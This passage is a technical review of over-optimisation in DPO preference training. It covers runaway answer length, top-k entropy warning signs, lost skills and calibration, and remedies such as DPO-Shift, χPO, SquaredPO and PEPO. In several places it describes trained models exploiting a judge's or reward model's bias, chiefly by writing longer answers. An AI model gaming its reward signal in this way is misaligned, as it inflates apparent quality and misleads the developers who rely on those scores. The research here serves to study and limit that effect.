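*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for raters who disagree. It shows that, with unlimited data, DPO orders responses by how often each one beats an alternative drawn from the dataset. This order matches the true one when all raters share the same rewards, but it can depend on which alternatives the dataset contains when their rewards differ.

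In one of their examples, two equally large groups of raters score three responses as follows.

| | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

The second response has the highest average. DPO's implicit reward also ranks it highest if the third response makes up 2% of the responses in the dataset and the other two appear equally often. If the third response's share rises to 4%, DPO ranks the first response highest instead. A lack of coverage cannot be the cause, because every response is in the data and there are unlimited labels. A separate reward model trained on the same anonymous votes would make the same mistake, so the problem isn't specific to DPO.

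The refusal experiment is a more practical test. The models wrote both responses in each pair themselves, so the pairs covered what they were likely to say, but few pairs compared a refusal with a harmful answer. Pairs of two refusals, however typical, gave the model little information about that distinction. More pairs of the same kind may not help, and Razin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which adding training samples made displacement worse.

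## What an over-optimised model does

When DPO moves probability to responses that no rater compared, the model's writing changes. Changes in length are the easiest to measure, because counting tokens requires no judge.

### Answers that keep growing

In both datasets used in the 2023 experiments, the preferred responses are only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the dialogue data and 37.9 against 35.2 in the Reddit summaries. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* reports that after DPO on these pairs, Pythia-2.8B wrote answers about twice as long on average as those in the data. Many were well outside the range of lengths it had trained on. Smaller values of β produced longer answers.

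Park and colleagues also tracked one dialogue training run over two passes through the data, with β at 0.1. Within the first tenth of the first pass, the answers became almost twice as long as the SFT model's, and the win rate against the preferred responses peaked. After that, length and KL divergence kept rising but the win rate did not. In a second run, with a length penalty in the loss, the answers hardly grew and the win rate rose throughout. The final model from this run beat the one trained without the penalty, with less than 40% of the KL divergence and answers little more than half as long.

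The team concludes that DPO probably converged early on this dataset because its answers quickly grew longer and GPT-4, the judge, favours long answers. This is a less flattering explanation of the speed reported in 2023. GPT-4's bias can explain why the win rate rose so fast, but not why it stopped rising while the answers kept growing. Either the bias levels off beyond some length, or other faults cancelled it out.

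Answer length also depends on more than distance from the reference model. Models trained with the penalty and a small β wrote answers as long as those of ordinary models trained with β at 0.5, even though they had moved further from the reference model. Their win rates were also higher, by close to 20% on dialogue, so some of the extra length in ordinary DPO seems useless. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) supports this, as its variant of DPO performed better with answers 10% to 40% shorter.

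### Length and the implicit reward

Park and colleagues then measured how well length predicts the implicit reward. Length barely predicted the reward on responses from the dataset, but it explained 30% to 46% of the variance in reward on the trained models' own answers. They interpret this as the DPO counterpart of reward exploitation in RLHF.

However, part of this link is arithmetic. The implicit reward is β times a sum of log-ratios, one for each token. On text that the trained model samples itself, the expected log-ratio at each position is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. If it averages 0.05 per token, the sum is 5 for a 100-token answer and 10 for a 200-token answer. Any model that has moved away from its reference will therefore show some correlation between length and implicit reward, whether or not it has learned to favour length. The doubling in answer length is stronger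 evidence of a learned preference for longer answers.

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) repeated the regression on their Reddit summary models, for every model size and checkpoint:

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \gamma\,|y| + \epsilon$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a sampled response, $\gamma$ is the slope, and $\epsilon$ is what length does not explain. Length explained much more of the variance in the 1B model than in the 2.8B and 6.9B models. At every size, it also explained more in runs with a tighter KL budget. The researchers suggest that a model with little capacity or a tight KL budget relies on the simplest feature that separates preferred from rejected responses.

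The regression is a poor gauge of over-optimisation because length explains less of the implicit reward in runs with loose KL budgets, which decline the most. Their answers are not necessarily shorter. As a model moves further from its starting point, other features of its writing change too, so length may account for a smaller share of a larger total.

Correcting for length does not remove over-optimisation either, since length is only one of the things a model can overdo. When Rafailov and colleagues added the length penalty to DPO for the 2.8B model, the win rate still rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and they suspect that the penalty may even make the decline worse. The penalised model did better once the comparison allowed for length, but at small KL divergences it did worse than the ordinary one. The dialogue run, by contrast, improved steadily, but it used a single β and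 stayed much closer to the reference model, so it may have ended before reaching its peak.

### Two warning signs in the next-token probabilities

A second group of signs is in how the model spreads its probability. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) used DPO, IPO and a hinge loss to train two Cohere chat models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other chat models.

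The best answers came from models in the middle of the range, both for the probability they gave the preferred responses and for the width of their margins. Under DPO and IPO, runs with very wide margins tended to get worse after about 1,000 steps, roughly half a pass through UltraFeedback.

A model can give good responses a higher probability and still produce worse output, because the preferred response is one particular wording and a model that concentrates on it moves back towards imitation. This can help with factual questions. Shi and colleagues found that models with a higher probability of preferred responses also scored better on two sets of trivia questions. But an open-ended request has many good answers, and lowering the probability of one wording a little leaves room for the others. Shi and colleagues also found that lower probabilities went with more varied wording across answers.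 The quality of the answers rose too at first, but later fell while the variety kept increasing.

To find where the useful part ends, they watch the $k$ most probable next tokens, with $k$ set to 10. The top-k probability mass is the sum of the probabilities of these tokens. The top-k entropy measures how evenly the model divides probability among them:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If the $p_i$ are rescaled to sum to one, $H$ ranges from zero, when one token has all the probability, to $\log_2 10$ (about 3.3), when all ten tokens are equally likely.

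An invented example with $k=3$ shows both signs. Token A continues the preferred response, B and C are alternatives, and thousands of other tokens share the remaining probability.

| | A | B | C | All others | Top-3 mass | Top-3 entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 12% | 6% | 2% | 98% | 0.86 |
| Early in training | 50% | 30% | 17% | 3% | 97% | 1.46 |
| Later, case 1 | 5% | 88% | 4% | 3% | 97% | 0.54 |
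| Later, case 2 | 25% | 22% | 20% | 33% | 67% | 1.58 |

Early in training, A loses probability to reasonable alternatives and the entropy rises. In case 1 the entropy then falls, because the model has become nearly certain of B. Shi and colleagues saw this reversal under DPO and IPO, often at about the time quality peaked. In case 2 the entropy stays high, but a third of the probability has moved to tokens outside the top three. They saw this pattern under the hinge loss. A model like this picks unlikely tokens more often and may, for example, switch languages in the middle of an answer.

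The warning sign is the reversal, not low entropy itself, because entropy was also low before training, when the model was sure of A. Entropy also cannot show whether B is worse than A. If B begins a better answer, case 1 is an improvement, even though the numbers are the same. Shi and colleagues suggest stopping training when entropy falls below a threshold, but they don't give a value for it. Their evidence comes from two models in the same family, with a reward model as judge.

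### Does preference training make answers more alike?

Variety rose in these runs, although the common view is that preference training makes a model repetitive. Both can be true because researchers measure variety in different ways. Shi and colleagues counted distinct word sequences across answers to different prompts. A model may vary its wording from prompt to prompt and still give nearly the same answer each time it is given the same prompt.

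An over-optimised model can become repetitive. In one test in *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), a DPO model used only 31 different words and heavily favoured a few of them, while a model trained on pairs chosen for variety used nearly twice as many at the same reward score. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that released chat models wrote stories that varied much less in meaning than those of the base models they came from, and that larger chat models' stories generally varied less than smaller ones'. Those chat models had gone through full post-training, so it is unknown how much of the lost variety was due to DPO. According to work cited in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some model families lose most of their variety during SFT and others during DPO.

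Variety also has little value if the extra answers are bad. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) counted only differences in meaning among valid answers, and found that preference-trained models were more diverse than base models by this measure. Their valid answers repeated one another more often than an SFT model's, but they produced enough additional valid answers to make up for it. The wording of their programs became more uniform, but the wording of their creative writing became more varied. A drop in variety is therefore a weak sign of over-optimisation unless quality also falls.

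### Skills that decline

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) has the most detailed measurements of lost skills. Yuan trained a 4B Qwen model to work with company filings, using DPO with log-probabilities averaged over each response's length and an added SFT term on the preferred responses. In about 70% of the 549 training pairs, a long analytical answer was preferred over a shorter one without its figures and dates. In the rest, a correct call to a software tool was preferred over a call to the wrong tool.

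Yuan tested three tasks with 160 questions each, before training and after 180 steps, and repeated the training with eight random seeds.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting a company, section and date from a passage | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.5 points |
| Writing a tool call | 98.8% | 95.2% | −3.5 points |
| Sorting a query into one of five categories | 93.8% | 63.6% | −30.2 points |

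The sorting task got worse in all eight runs, though final accuracy ranged from 49% to 77%. It requires only a label, whereas most of the pairs reward long answers. Yuan considers this mismatch a plausible explanation but, with only three tasks, does not claim to have shown it. Including examples of a skill in the training data did not fully protect it. Tool calls got slightly worse despite such examples, while extraction held up without any.

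Early on, the model almost never gave an invalid label. Midway through, 20% of its answers used invented labels that had the right style but weren't among the five categories. By the end, that share had fallen to 11%. Meanwhile, the share of valid but wrong labels rose from 15% to 26%. A developer who tracked only invalid labels would have thought the model was recovering.

This damage occurred even though the SFT term kept the probability of the preferred responses roughly constant. More than 96% of the growth in the margin came from lowering the probability of rejected responses. Correct answers to the test questions did become less probable, by about 14% per token for extraction, 65% for tool calls and 77% for sorting. Accuracy on tool calls still hardly changed, because at temperature 0 the model outputs the most probable token, so the correct token can lose a lot of probability before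 the model makes a mistake.

The experiment used one small model, artificial preference pairs and a method that updates only a few of the weights. Accuracy on the sorting task dropped by almost 9 points after just 20 steps. Training began at its full learning rate, so some of that drop may come from abrupt early updates rather than over-optimisation.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral-7B with DPO for ten passes through the data and tested its factual knowledge on 22,267 questions. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if the model gave its tokens an average probability of at least 95%. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

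| Passes through the data | Accuracy | Confident errors | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% | 1,630 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 46.8% | 1,890 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 45.8% | 2,045 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 43.8% | 2,409 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 42.9% | 2,137 | 0.41 |

The model became less accurate and, for most of the run, more confident in its mistakes. Its score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell by less than a point. Overfitting may account for much of the change, because the model was trained for ten passes and most DPO experiments use one or two. With Qwen3-8B, the top answer token's lead did not keep growing as it had in Mistral. Huang and colleagues also report that chat models make 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as their base models, but that comparison includes the effects of SFT and chat formatting, so it is weak evidence about DPO alone.

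Results in mathematics range from small gains to collapse. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) reports how ordinary DPO changed four models' scores on GSM8K, a school arithmetic benchmark. One model gained 0.9 points, two lost 7.0 and 16.2 points, and the fourth, Qwen2-7B-SFT, fell from 88.3% to 27.3%. A method that compares single steps of a solution did not cause such losses on the same models, so preference training in general was not the cause. The paper proposes a rival to DPO, and a collapse this severe may partly reflect poor training settings.

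Elsewhere the changes are much smaller. *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025) found that, in three families of 1.5B models, DPO on randomly chosen pairs lowered scores on competition problems by 0.8 to 1.1 points and slightly raised them on school arithmetic. *FocalPO* (2025) reports that DPO raised the benchmark average but lowered scores in knowledge and arithmetic. DPO can also improve instruction following. In *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026), it raised the share of IFEval prompts that a model handled correctly from 52.7% to 54.9%. Tülu gained 11 points on MATH from a 3B model's answers, so preference training does not always damage reasoning. The outcome depends on the pairs, the settings and how closely the skill resembles what the labels reward.

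### Telling damage from an intended change

A longer answer may be more thorough, and raters may have good reasons to prefer it. A model must also go beyond the range of the data to write something better than every preferred response, so doing so does not prove damage. Damage is clear from the labels alone in only a few cases, such as the chat models that refused fewer unsafe requests after training in which refusals were always preferred to compliance.

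For other traits, a developer can train a second model on pairs in which both responses match in that trait. If the preferred and rejected responses are equally long and the model's answers still double in length, the increase did not come from a preference for length in the labels. Geng and colleagues used this kind of control for the model with 81 bold sections. The control identifies the cause, but deciding whether the new length is too long still requires judging the quality of the answers.

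A simpler check is to compare the win rate with and without an adjustment for length. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports both for AlpacaEval 2. If the raw win rate rises from 50% to 60% but the adjusted one only reaches 51%, most of the gain came from longer answers. The adjustment corrects for the judge's bias toward length but not for its other biases.

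Tasks that a program can score don't need a model judge. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that the designers of IFEval, which has 541 instructions, meant it to minimise the biases of model judges. Standard benchmarks of knowledge and arithmetic also avoid these biases, but they could easily miss a loss like the one in Yuan's sorting task. The test set therefore needs some tasks from the model's actual use, including ones whose format differs from that of the preferred responses.

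Tasks like extraction should be scored both strictly and leniently. Midway through Yuan's training, extraction accuracy fell to 62% under exact matching because the model had started writing section names differently, such as "1" instead of "Item 1". When the scorer treated the two as equal, accuracy was 99%. If only the strict score falls, the model has kept the skill and changed its style, which can still break software that expects the old format.

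A small test can also miss a real loss, because "no significant difference" may only mean that there were too few questions. Yuan instead used an equivalence test, which counts a skill as preserved only if the whole 90% confidence interval stays within a limit set in advance, here a change of 5 points. Extraction passed, but tool calls did not. Their average loss was only 3.5 points, but the interval over questions extended to a loss of 5.3.

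The training loss gives no useful warning of over-optimisation, but a developer can also record answer length, top-k entropy and top-k mass at every checkpoint, since these need neither a judge nor correct answers. They don't measure quality, but they show which checkpoints to compare, so that people can read pairs of answers from just before and just after the turn.

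## Methods that limit over-optimisation, and how well they work

Developers can compare checkpoints to see when quality has started to fall, but this does not prevent the fall. They might prevent it by changing preference training to keep the model closer to its starting point, stop the probability of the preferred responses from falling, replace the KL penalty, combine several models or add fresh data.

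To test directly whether a method limits over-optimisation, researchers can keep training past the point where ordinary DPO's performance declines and check whether the new method's performance declines too. Many papers compare only final scores, often after a single pass through the data. A method can get a higher final score because it reaches a better peak, even if its performance would decline just as much with further training.

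### Staying closer to the starting model

The simplest remedy is a larger β, but this gives up some of the improvement because it limits how far the model can move towards better answers. In the three-answer example, the ideal model with β at 5 still lost to the preferred responses.

When labels never conflict, a larger β slows the margin's growth but doesn't stop it. In the two-response model of DPO, with β at 1 instead of 0.1, the margin has widened by only 9 at time 10,000, but it reaches 12 by time 100,000 and keeps growing. The margin has a limit only if some labels conflict or the loss has a fixed target, as IPO's does. IPO declined less in the summary experiments.

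Early stopping needs no new loss, only a way to choose the checkpoint. In DPO runs on UltraFeedback, Barla and colleagues found that the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was not the best one, and that a higher validation loss tended to go with a higher win rate. Early stopping is still possible, because a judge can compare saved checkpoints, though this takes extra work. Barla and colleagues rule it out because a developer cannot monitor the win rate during training, but they report each method at the epoch with its best win rate.

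Other methods vary the restraint during training. β-DPO sets β for each batch according to the current margins. ε-DPO, from Lee and colleagues, chooses it pair by pair. It estimates how the model would score tokens if β were slightly smaller or larger by extrapolating between two sets of scores that DPO already computes. For a slightly smaller β, the estimate is

$$(1+\varepsilon)\, f_\theta - \varepsilon\, f_{\text{ref}}$$

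where $f_\theta$ and $f_{\text{ref}}$ are the trained and reference models' token scores before the softmax, and ε is a small constant. If a smaller β would steadily widen the margin on a pair, ε-DPO uses the smaller value for that pair, and if a larger β would widen it, ε-DPO uses the larger one. This needs no extra passes through either model, whereas TR-DPO spends computing time on updating its reference.

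Most of the evidence for ε-DPO is higher final scores on chat benchmarks. The earlier plots of quality against KL divergence have too few points to show whether ε-DPO prevents quality from declining.

### Anchoring the preferred responses

Another group of methods makes it costly for the preferred responses to lose probability. The most direct adds an SFT term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\right]$$

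If both responses' probabilities fall by the same factor, the DPO loss doesn't change, but the added SFT term raises the total loss. The SFT term also keeps pushing up the preferred response's probability after the DPO term has little effect, so a large SFT weight α moves the model back towards imitating the preferred responses. This weight is a new setting to tune.

Liu, Lu and colleagues gave this combination a theoretical basis in 2024. According to Barla and colleagues, they showed that a model trained this way will be nearly as good as any model whose responses the preference data cover well. The proof assumes that the data also cover a base model well.

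In practice, an SFT term protects the preferred responses but not necessarily anything else. Yuan's training on company filings included one and still badly damaged performance on the sorting task. In the refusal experiment, an SFT term helped less than filtering out pairs of similar responses.

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues introduced DPO-Positive in 2024. It instead adds a penalty that applies only while the model being trained gives a preferred response a lower probability than the reference model does. Otherwise, the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO. Like the SFT term, the penalty adds a coefficient to tune.

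Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, weaken the push against the rejected response instead. They multiply its implicit reward by a factor λ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Shift}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \lambda\,\beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

As before, $\rho(y)$ is the trained model's probability of a response divided by the reference model's. If both log-ratios fall by δ, the bracket shrinks by $(1-\lambda)\beta\delta$, so the loss rises. With β at 0.1, a shared fall of 40 lowers the bracket by 1 if λ is 0.75 and by 0.2 if λ is 0.95. Under ordinary DPO, where λ is 1, a shared fall doesn't change the loss.

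The team reports that Llama 3 8B soon produced unreadable text with λ at 1.05. The same calculation explains this failure, because when λ is above 1, the loss can decrease without limit as both responses become less probable together.

Pushing the rejected response down less can also reduce the separation between the two responses. Yang, Jiang and colleagues prove that after one training step, the preferred response's log-probability under DPO-Shift differs from its value under DPO by $1-\lambda$ times a quantity that depends on how far the two responses' gradients overlap. When the overlap is positive, training on one response moves the other in the same direction, so DPO-Shift leaves the preferred response more probable than DPO does. On UltraFeedback, the overlap was positive for 71% of test pairs. By a similar calculation, DPO-Shift left 82% of pairs less clearly separated than DPO would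 have. λ therefore controls the trade-off between keeping the preferred response probable and separating it from the rejected one.

The team trained two models for one pass through UltraFeedback and tested them on MT-Bench, which uses a judge model to score answers in 80 conversations on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
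| DPO-Shift, λ = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| DPO-Shift, λ = 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| DPO-Shift, λ = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, λ rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |

The low scores at λ = 0.5 show that too much anchoring prevents the model from learning most of what it could from the rejected responses. The evidence for a milder setting is weak. Of the 16 settings tested, seven beat DPO with Llama, three with Qwen, and only two with both. When 16 settings are compared on only 80 conversations, the best one will often beat DPO by chance.

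Yang, Jiang and colleagues also report higher win rates for DPO-Shift than for DPO, but they asked the judge to consider how close each answer was to the dataset's reference answer, and DPO-Shift is designed to bring answers closer to the data. These results show that DPO-Shift limits likelihood displacement, but because they are all final scores, they don't show whether it prevents quality from falling in a longer run.

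### Changing the penalty

DPO inherits its penalty from the KL divergence, and other penalties lead to other losses. A general family of penalties has the form

$$D_f(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

The function $f$ sets the charge for each change in probability, and $f(t) = t\log t$ gives back the KL divergence. The derivation of DPO works as before, except that the implicit reward becomes β times $f'(\rho)$, the slope of the charge. The loss is then

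$$\mathcal{L}_f = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta f'(\rho(y_w)) - \beta f'(\rho(y_l))\big)\Big]$$

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) identifies which functions allow this. For well-behaved functions, the function's slope must go to minus infinity as the ratio goes to zero. Otherwise the ideal model may give some responses a probability of exactly zero, which makes it impossible to recover their rewards from the model.

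Two recent losses follow this recipe. Chi-squared preference optimisation, or χPO, which Huang, Zhan and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses

$$f(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}(t-1)^2 + t\log t, \qquad f'(t) = t + \log t$$

The squared part is the chi-squared divergence. Its slope is finite at zero, so it needs the KL part beside it. Pipano and colleagues propose SquaredPO, which uses

$$f(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2, \qquad f'(t) = \frac{\log t}{t}$$

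The table shows the implicit reward, divided by β, that each loss assigns to a response whose probability has changed. Adding a constant sets the value to zero for a response whose probability is unchanged.

| Probability relative to the reference model | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 times | −4.6 | −5.6 | −461 |
| 0.1 times | −2.3 | −3.2 | −23 |
| unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.7 times | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.37 |
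| 10 times | 2.3 | 11.3 | 0.23 |
| 100 times | 4.6 | 103.6 | 0.05 |

χPO differs from DPO mainly when a response gains probability. A response needs a much larger reward to become 100 times as probable, so a small error in the estimated reward can no longer produce an enormous change. With β at 0.1, a response with one point more than a response that keeps its old probability becomes only about 9 times as probable in χPO's ideal solution, compared with about 22,000 times in DPO's.

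SquaredPO differs mainly when a response loses probability. The response's implicit reward then drops steeply, so if a preferred response starts to become less likely, training soon pushes its probability strongly back up.

SquaredPO also behaves oddly when a response becomes much more probable. Its implicit reward peaks when the response is 2.7 times as probable as before, and then declines. If a preferred response has passed this point, the loss lowers its probability, which may be useful. But if training on other pairs has pushed a rejected response past the same point, the loss on its own pair makes it even more probable.

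### What the chi-squared penalty guarantees

The theory behind χPO concerns how well the data cover the responses that a model gives. Barla and colleagues measure this with a coefficient that, for a single prompt, is

$$C(\pi) = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset. In one of their tests, a prompt has three possible responses, which make up 4%, 93% and 3% of the data, and the second one is best. For a model that always gives the best response, the coefficient is about 1.1. For a model that always gives the third, it is 33.

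The known guarantees for DPO depend on the largest coefficient that any model could have, here 33, because DPO might overestimate how good a rare response is and learn to produce it. The guarantee for χPO depends only on the coefficient of the model it is compared with, here 1.1. Under this guarantee, χPO produces a model nearly as good as any that the data cover well, even if the data cover other models badly.

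The penalty achieves this because the chi-squared divergence is half of the same sum, with the reference model in place of $\pi_{\text{data}}$, minus one half. If the trained model puts all its probability on a response that the reference model gives once in a million times, the KL divergence is 13.8, but the chi-squared divergence is about 500,000. The penalty therefore keeps the model to responses that raters have had a chance to judge, if the data also came from the reference model.

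That condition often isn't met. For instance, GPT-4 and other models wrote the responses in UltraFeedback, but developers use those responses to train models that would have written different ones. Barla and colleagues repeated their three-response test with a reference model that almost always gives the third response. χPO then steered the model away from the best response, treating it as poorly covered by the data even though it made up 93% of the data.

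### The test of displacement-resistant losses

Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss also follows from a different optimisation problem, in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. The full KL penalty, summed over all responses, cannot be negative. A penalty on only two responses can be, because each response's term is proportional to $t \log t$, where $t$ is the response's probability divided by its probability under the reference model. This term is negative whenever $t$ lies between 0 and 1 and lowest at $t = 1/e$, about 0.37, so lowering a response's probability to that fraction of its reference value reduces the total penalty.

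Pipano and colleagues prove that if some response outside the data has a reward at least as high as those inside it, the ideal solution of this second problem cuts the probability of every response in the data to 37% of its old value or less. Such a response is likely to exist when the data contain only two responses per prompt. For χPO, the limit is 57%. SquaredPO's penalty is lowest when a response's probability is unchanged, so lowering the probability doesn't reduce the penalty. Pipano and colleagues call a loss with this property displacement-resistant.

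In their analysis, the property is necessary for avoiding displacement, but they do not prove that it is sufficient. Their theorem is also limited to ideal solutions and does not describe the path that training takes.

Their main experiment is a real test of over-optimisation. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four passes over about 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, with β at 0.01, and had GPT-4 compare its summaries of 512 held-out posts with the starting model's.

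| Passes through the data | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

DPO got much worse and χPO slightly worse, while SquaredPO stayed level at about 50%, which is what the untrained model would score against itself. The experiment shows that SquaredPO avoids the damage, but not whether it preserves an improvement, because no method produced much of one. DPO may have had a better checkpoint within the first pass, as the loosely constrained Pythia models did, but the first measurement came at the end of that pass.

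Using the same β for every method also favours SquaredPO. With β at 0.01, DPO's weight on a pair falls below 5% only after the log-ratio between the two responses has widened by 300. If the preferred response keeps its probability, SquaredPO's weight falls that low once the rejected response has dropped to about 1.4% of its old probability, which widens the log-ratio by only 4.3. DPO with a larger β might have declined much less. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings and say they did not tune them for SquaredPO, which may have lowered its quality somewhat in the first pass.

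They also tracked the probability of individual preferred responses. Under DPO, 99.63% of the responses that had become less likely by the end of the first training pass became even less likely in each of the next three passes, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. When a much smaller model, Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, was trained on UltraFeedback, the shares were 35.57% under DPO and 1.64% under SquaredPO.

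The contrast is large in both settings, though a decline under DPO was nearly certain only in the first. These shares show whether probability rose or fell, not by how much. Preferred responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but they lost less, and the most extreme drops disappeared. Because such drops can be harmless, the win rates are better evidence that SquaredPO prevents damage.

Pipano and colleagues tested the models on general chat benchmarks only after the first pass. DPO's length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2 was 29.6%, compared with 29.3% for χPO and 29.2% for SquaredPO. The new losses therefore lowered the score only slightly, but these results don't show whether they limit over-optimisation.

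### Requiring several models to agree

Barla and colleagues propose a method that does not need to know where the data came from. Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization (PEPO) splits the preference pairs into $L$ separate parts and trains one model on each. The loss is DPO's with a small positive number added inside the bracket, which makes each model estimate a smaller difference between the two responses. PEPO then gives each response a probability based on the least favourable of the models:

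$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \min_{\ell}\; \pi^{\ell}(y \mid x)\, e^{-\zeta^{\ell}(x)}$$

The correction $\zeta^\ell(x)$ puts the models' implicit rewards for a prompt on a common scale. An invented example with two models shows what happens without the correction.

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Second model | 50% | 10% | 40% |
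| Average of the two | 55% | 20% | 25% |
| PEPO | 71% | 14% | 14% |

Only the second model gives C a high probability, so that probability may come from chance patterns in one part of the data. Taking the minimum across the models removes most of it, and a mistake remains only if every model makes it.

Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO's guarantee depends only on the coverage of the comparison model, even when the source of the data is unknown. The proof applies only to the tabular case, in which every response has its own parameter, and the amount of data it requires grows with the square of the number of possible responses. For two-token responses, that square is already about 6 × 10¹⁸, so the theorem supports the principle but gives no guarantee for a dataset of realistic size. The guarantees for χPO and for DPO with an SFT term extend to more general models but require more knowledge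 of the data, and no method yet has both advantages.

Barla and colleagues tested for over-optimisation by training three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback for several epochs and comparing their answers on AlpacaEval 2 with those of the starting models. With DPO, the win rate rose for a few epochs and then dropped considerably for every model. With PEPO, and the data split into two or three parts depending on the model, the win rate rose and then levelled off. Using more parts lowered the win rates of two of the models, because each part then held too few pairs.

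Some of this stability may arise because each of PEPO's models sees only a half or a third of the data in an epoch. If the batch size is the same, each model makes only a half or a third as many updates per epoch as DPO, so a plot by epochs shows PEPO at an earlier stage of training than DPO.

The comparison with other remedies uses each method's best epoch.

| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with an SFT term |
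|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The table gives win rates against the starting model, with standard errors of 1.2 to 1.6 points. PEPO clearly has the highest peak win rate, but the table does not show which method declines least after its peak.

Generating text with PEPO is slower because every model in the ensemble has to score it. Memory is a smaller problem because the models differ only in small add-on modules. The exact procedure draws a whole response from one model and keeps it with a probability that depends on how much the others agree. This can reject so many responses that Barla and colleagues used a faster approximation for their main tests, which takes the minimum across the models at each token. The theorem does not cover this approximation. PEPO also doesn't produce a single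 model that a developer could train further, so it suits only the last stage of training.

### Fresh responses, with and without labels

All the remedies so far use a fixed dataset. Another approach is to sample new responses from the model during training and have a rater compare them, so that responses that become more likely enter the data. A model that had drifted from "No" to "Yes", as in the one-token experiments, would soon produce "Yes", and the rater could reject it.

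In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) cite several studies reporting that training with fresh samples works better than training on a fixed dataset alone. Most of this evidence, like the experiments of Shi, Zhou and Du, is about final scores. The experiments that Nguyen and colleagues review test over-optimisation more directly, and there fresh samples reduced the decline but did not prevent it.

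Replacing only the rejected responses with new ones, as Pan and colleagues did, seems to help less. In that set-up, no rater judges whether a new response is better than the old preferred one.

Labelling fresh responses brings back the sampling and judging that DPO was designed to avoid. If a reward model does the judging, it also brings back the risk that the language model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

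A cheaper option uses fresh responses without labels. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, describe an earlier method of this kind, HyPO, which trains on fixed preference pairs and estimates the KL divergence from the model's own samples:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

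The weight γ sets the strength of the added KL penalty, which applies to whatever the model currently writes. The penalty does not distinguish good new responses from bad ones, so it limits drift towards both. The theory behind it requires good data coverage only for models near the reference model, but the penalty does not itself provide that coverage.

The paper's own method, ComPO, trains on pairs of similar responses instead of discarding them. It makes small random changes to the model's output layer, checks whether each change makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combines these yes-or-no results into an update. A change that lowers both probabilities does not count as an improvement, even if it reduces the DPO loss. An online version adjusts its step size according to the KL divergence on fresh, unlabelled responses.

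Chen, Chen and colleagues report higher win rates for ComPO than for existing direct methods across five model families, including after adjusting for length. They also report changes in probability consistent with less displacement. Their convergence proof covers a basic version of ComPO and assumes, among other things, that only a small share of the parameters matters much at each step. Neither the proof nor the win rates show how quality would change in a much longer training run.

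### When repeated rounds settle, oscillate or collapse

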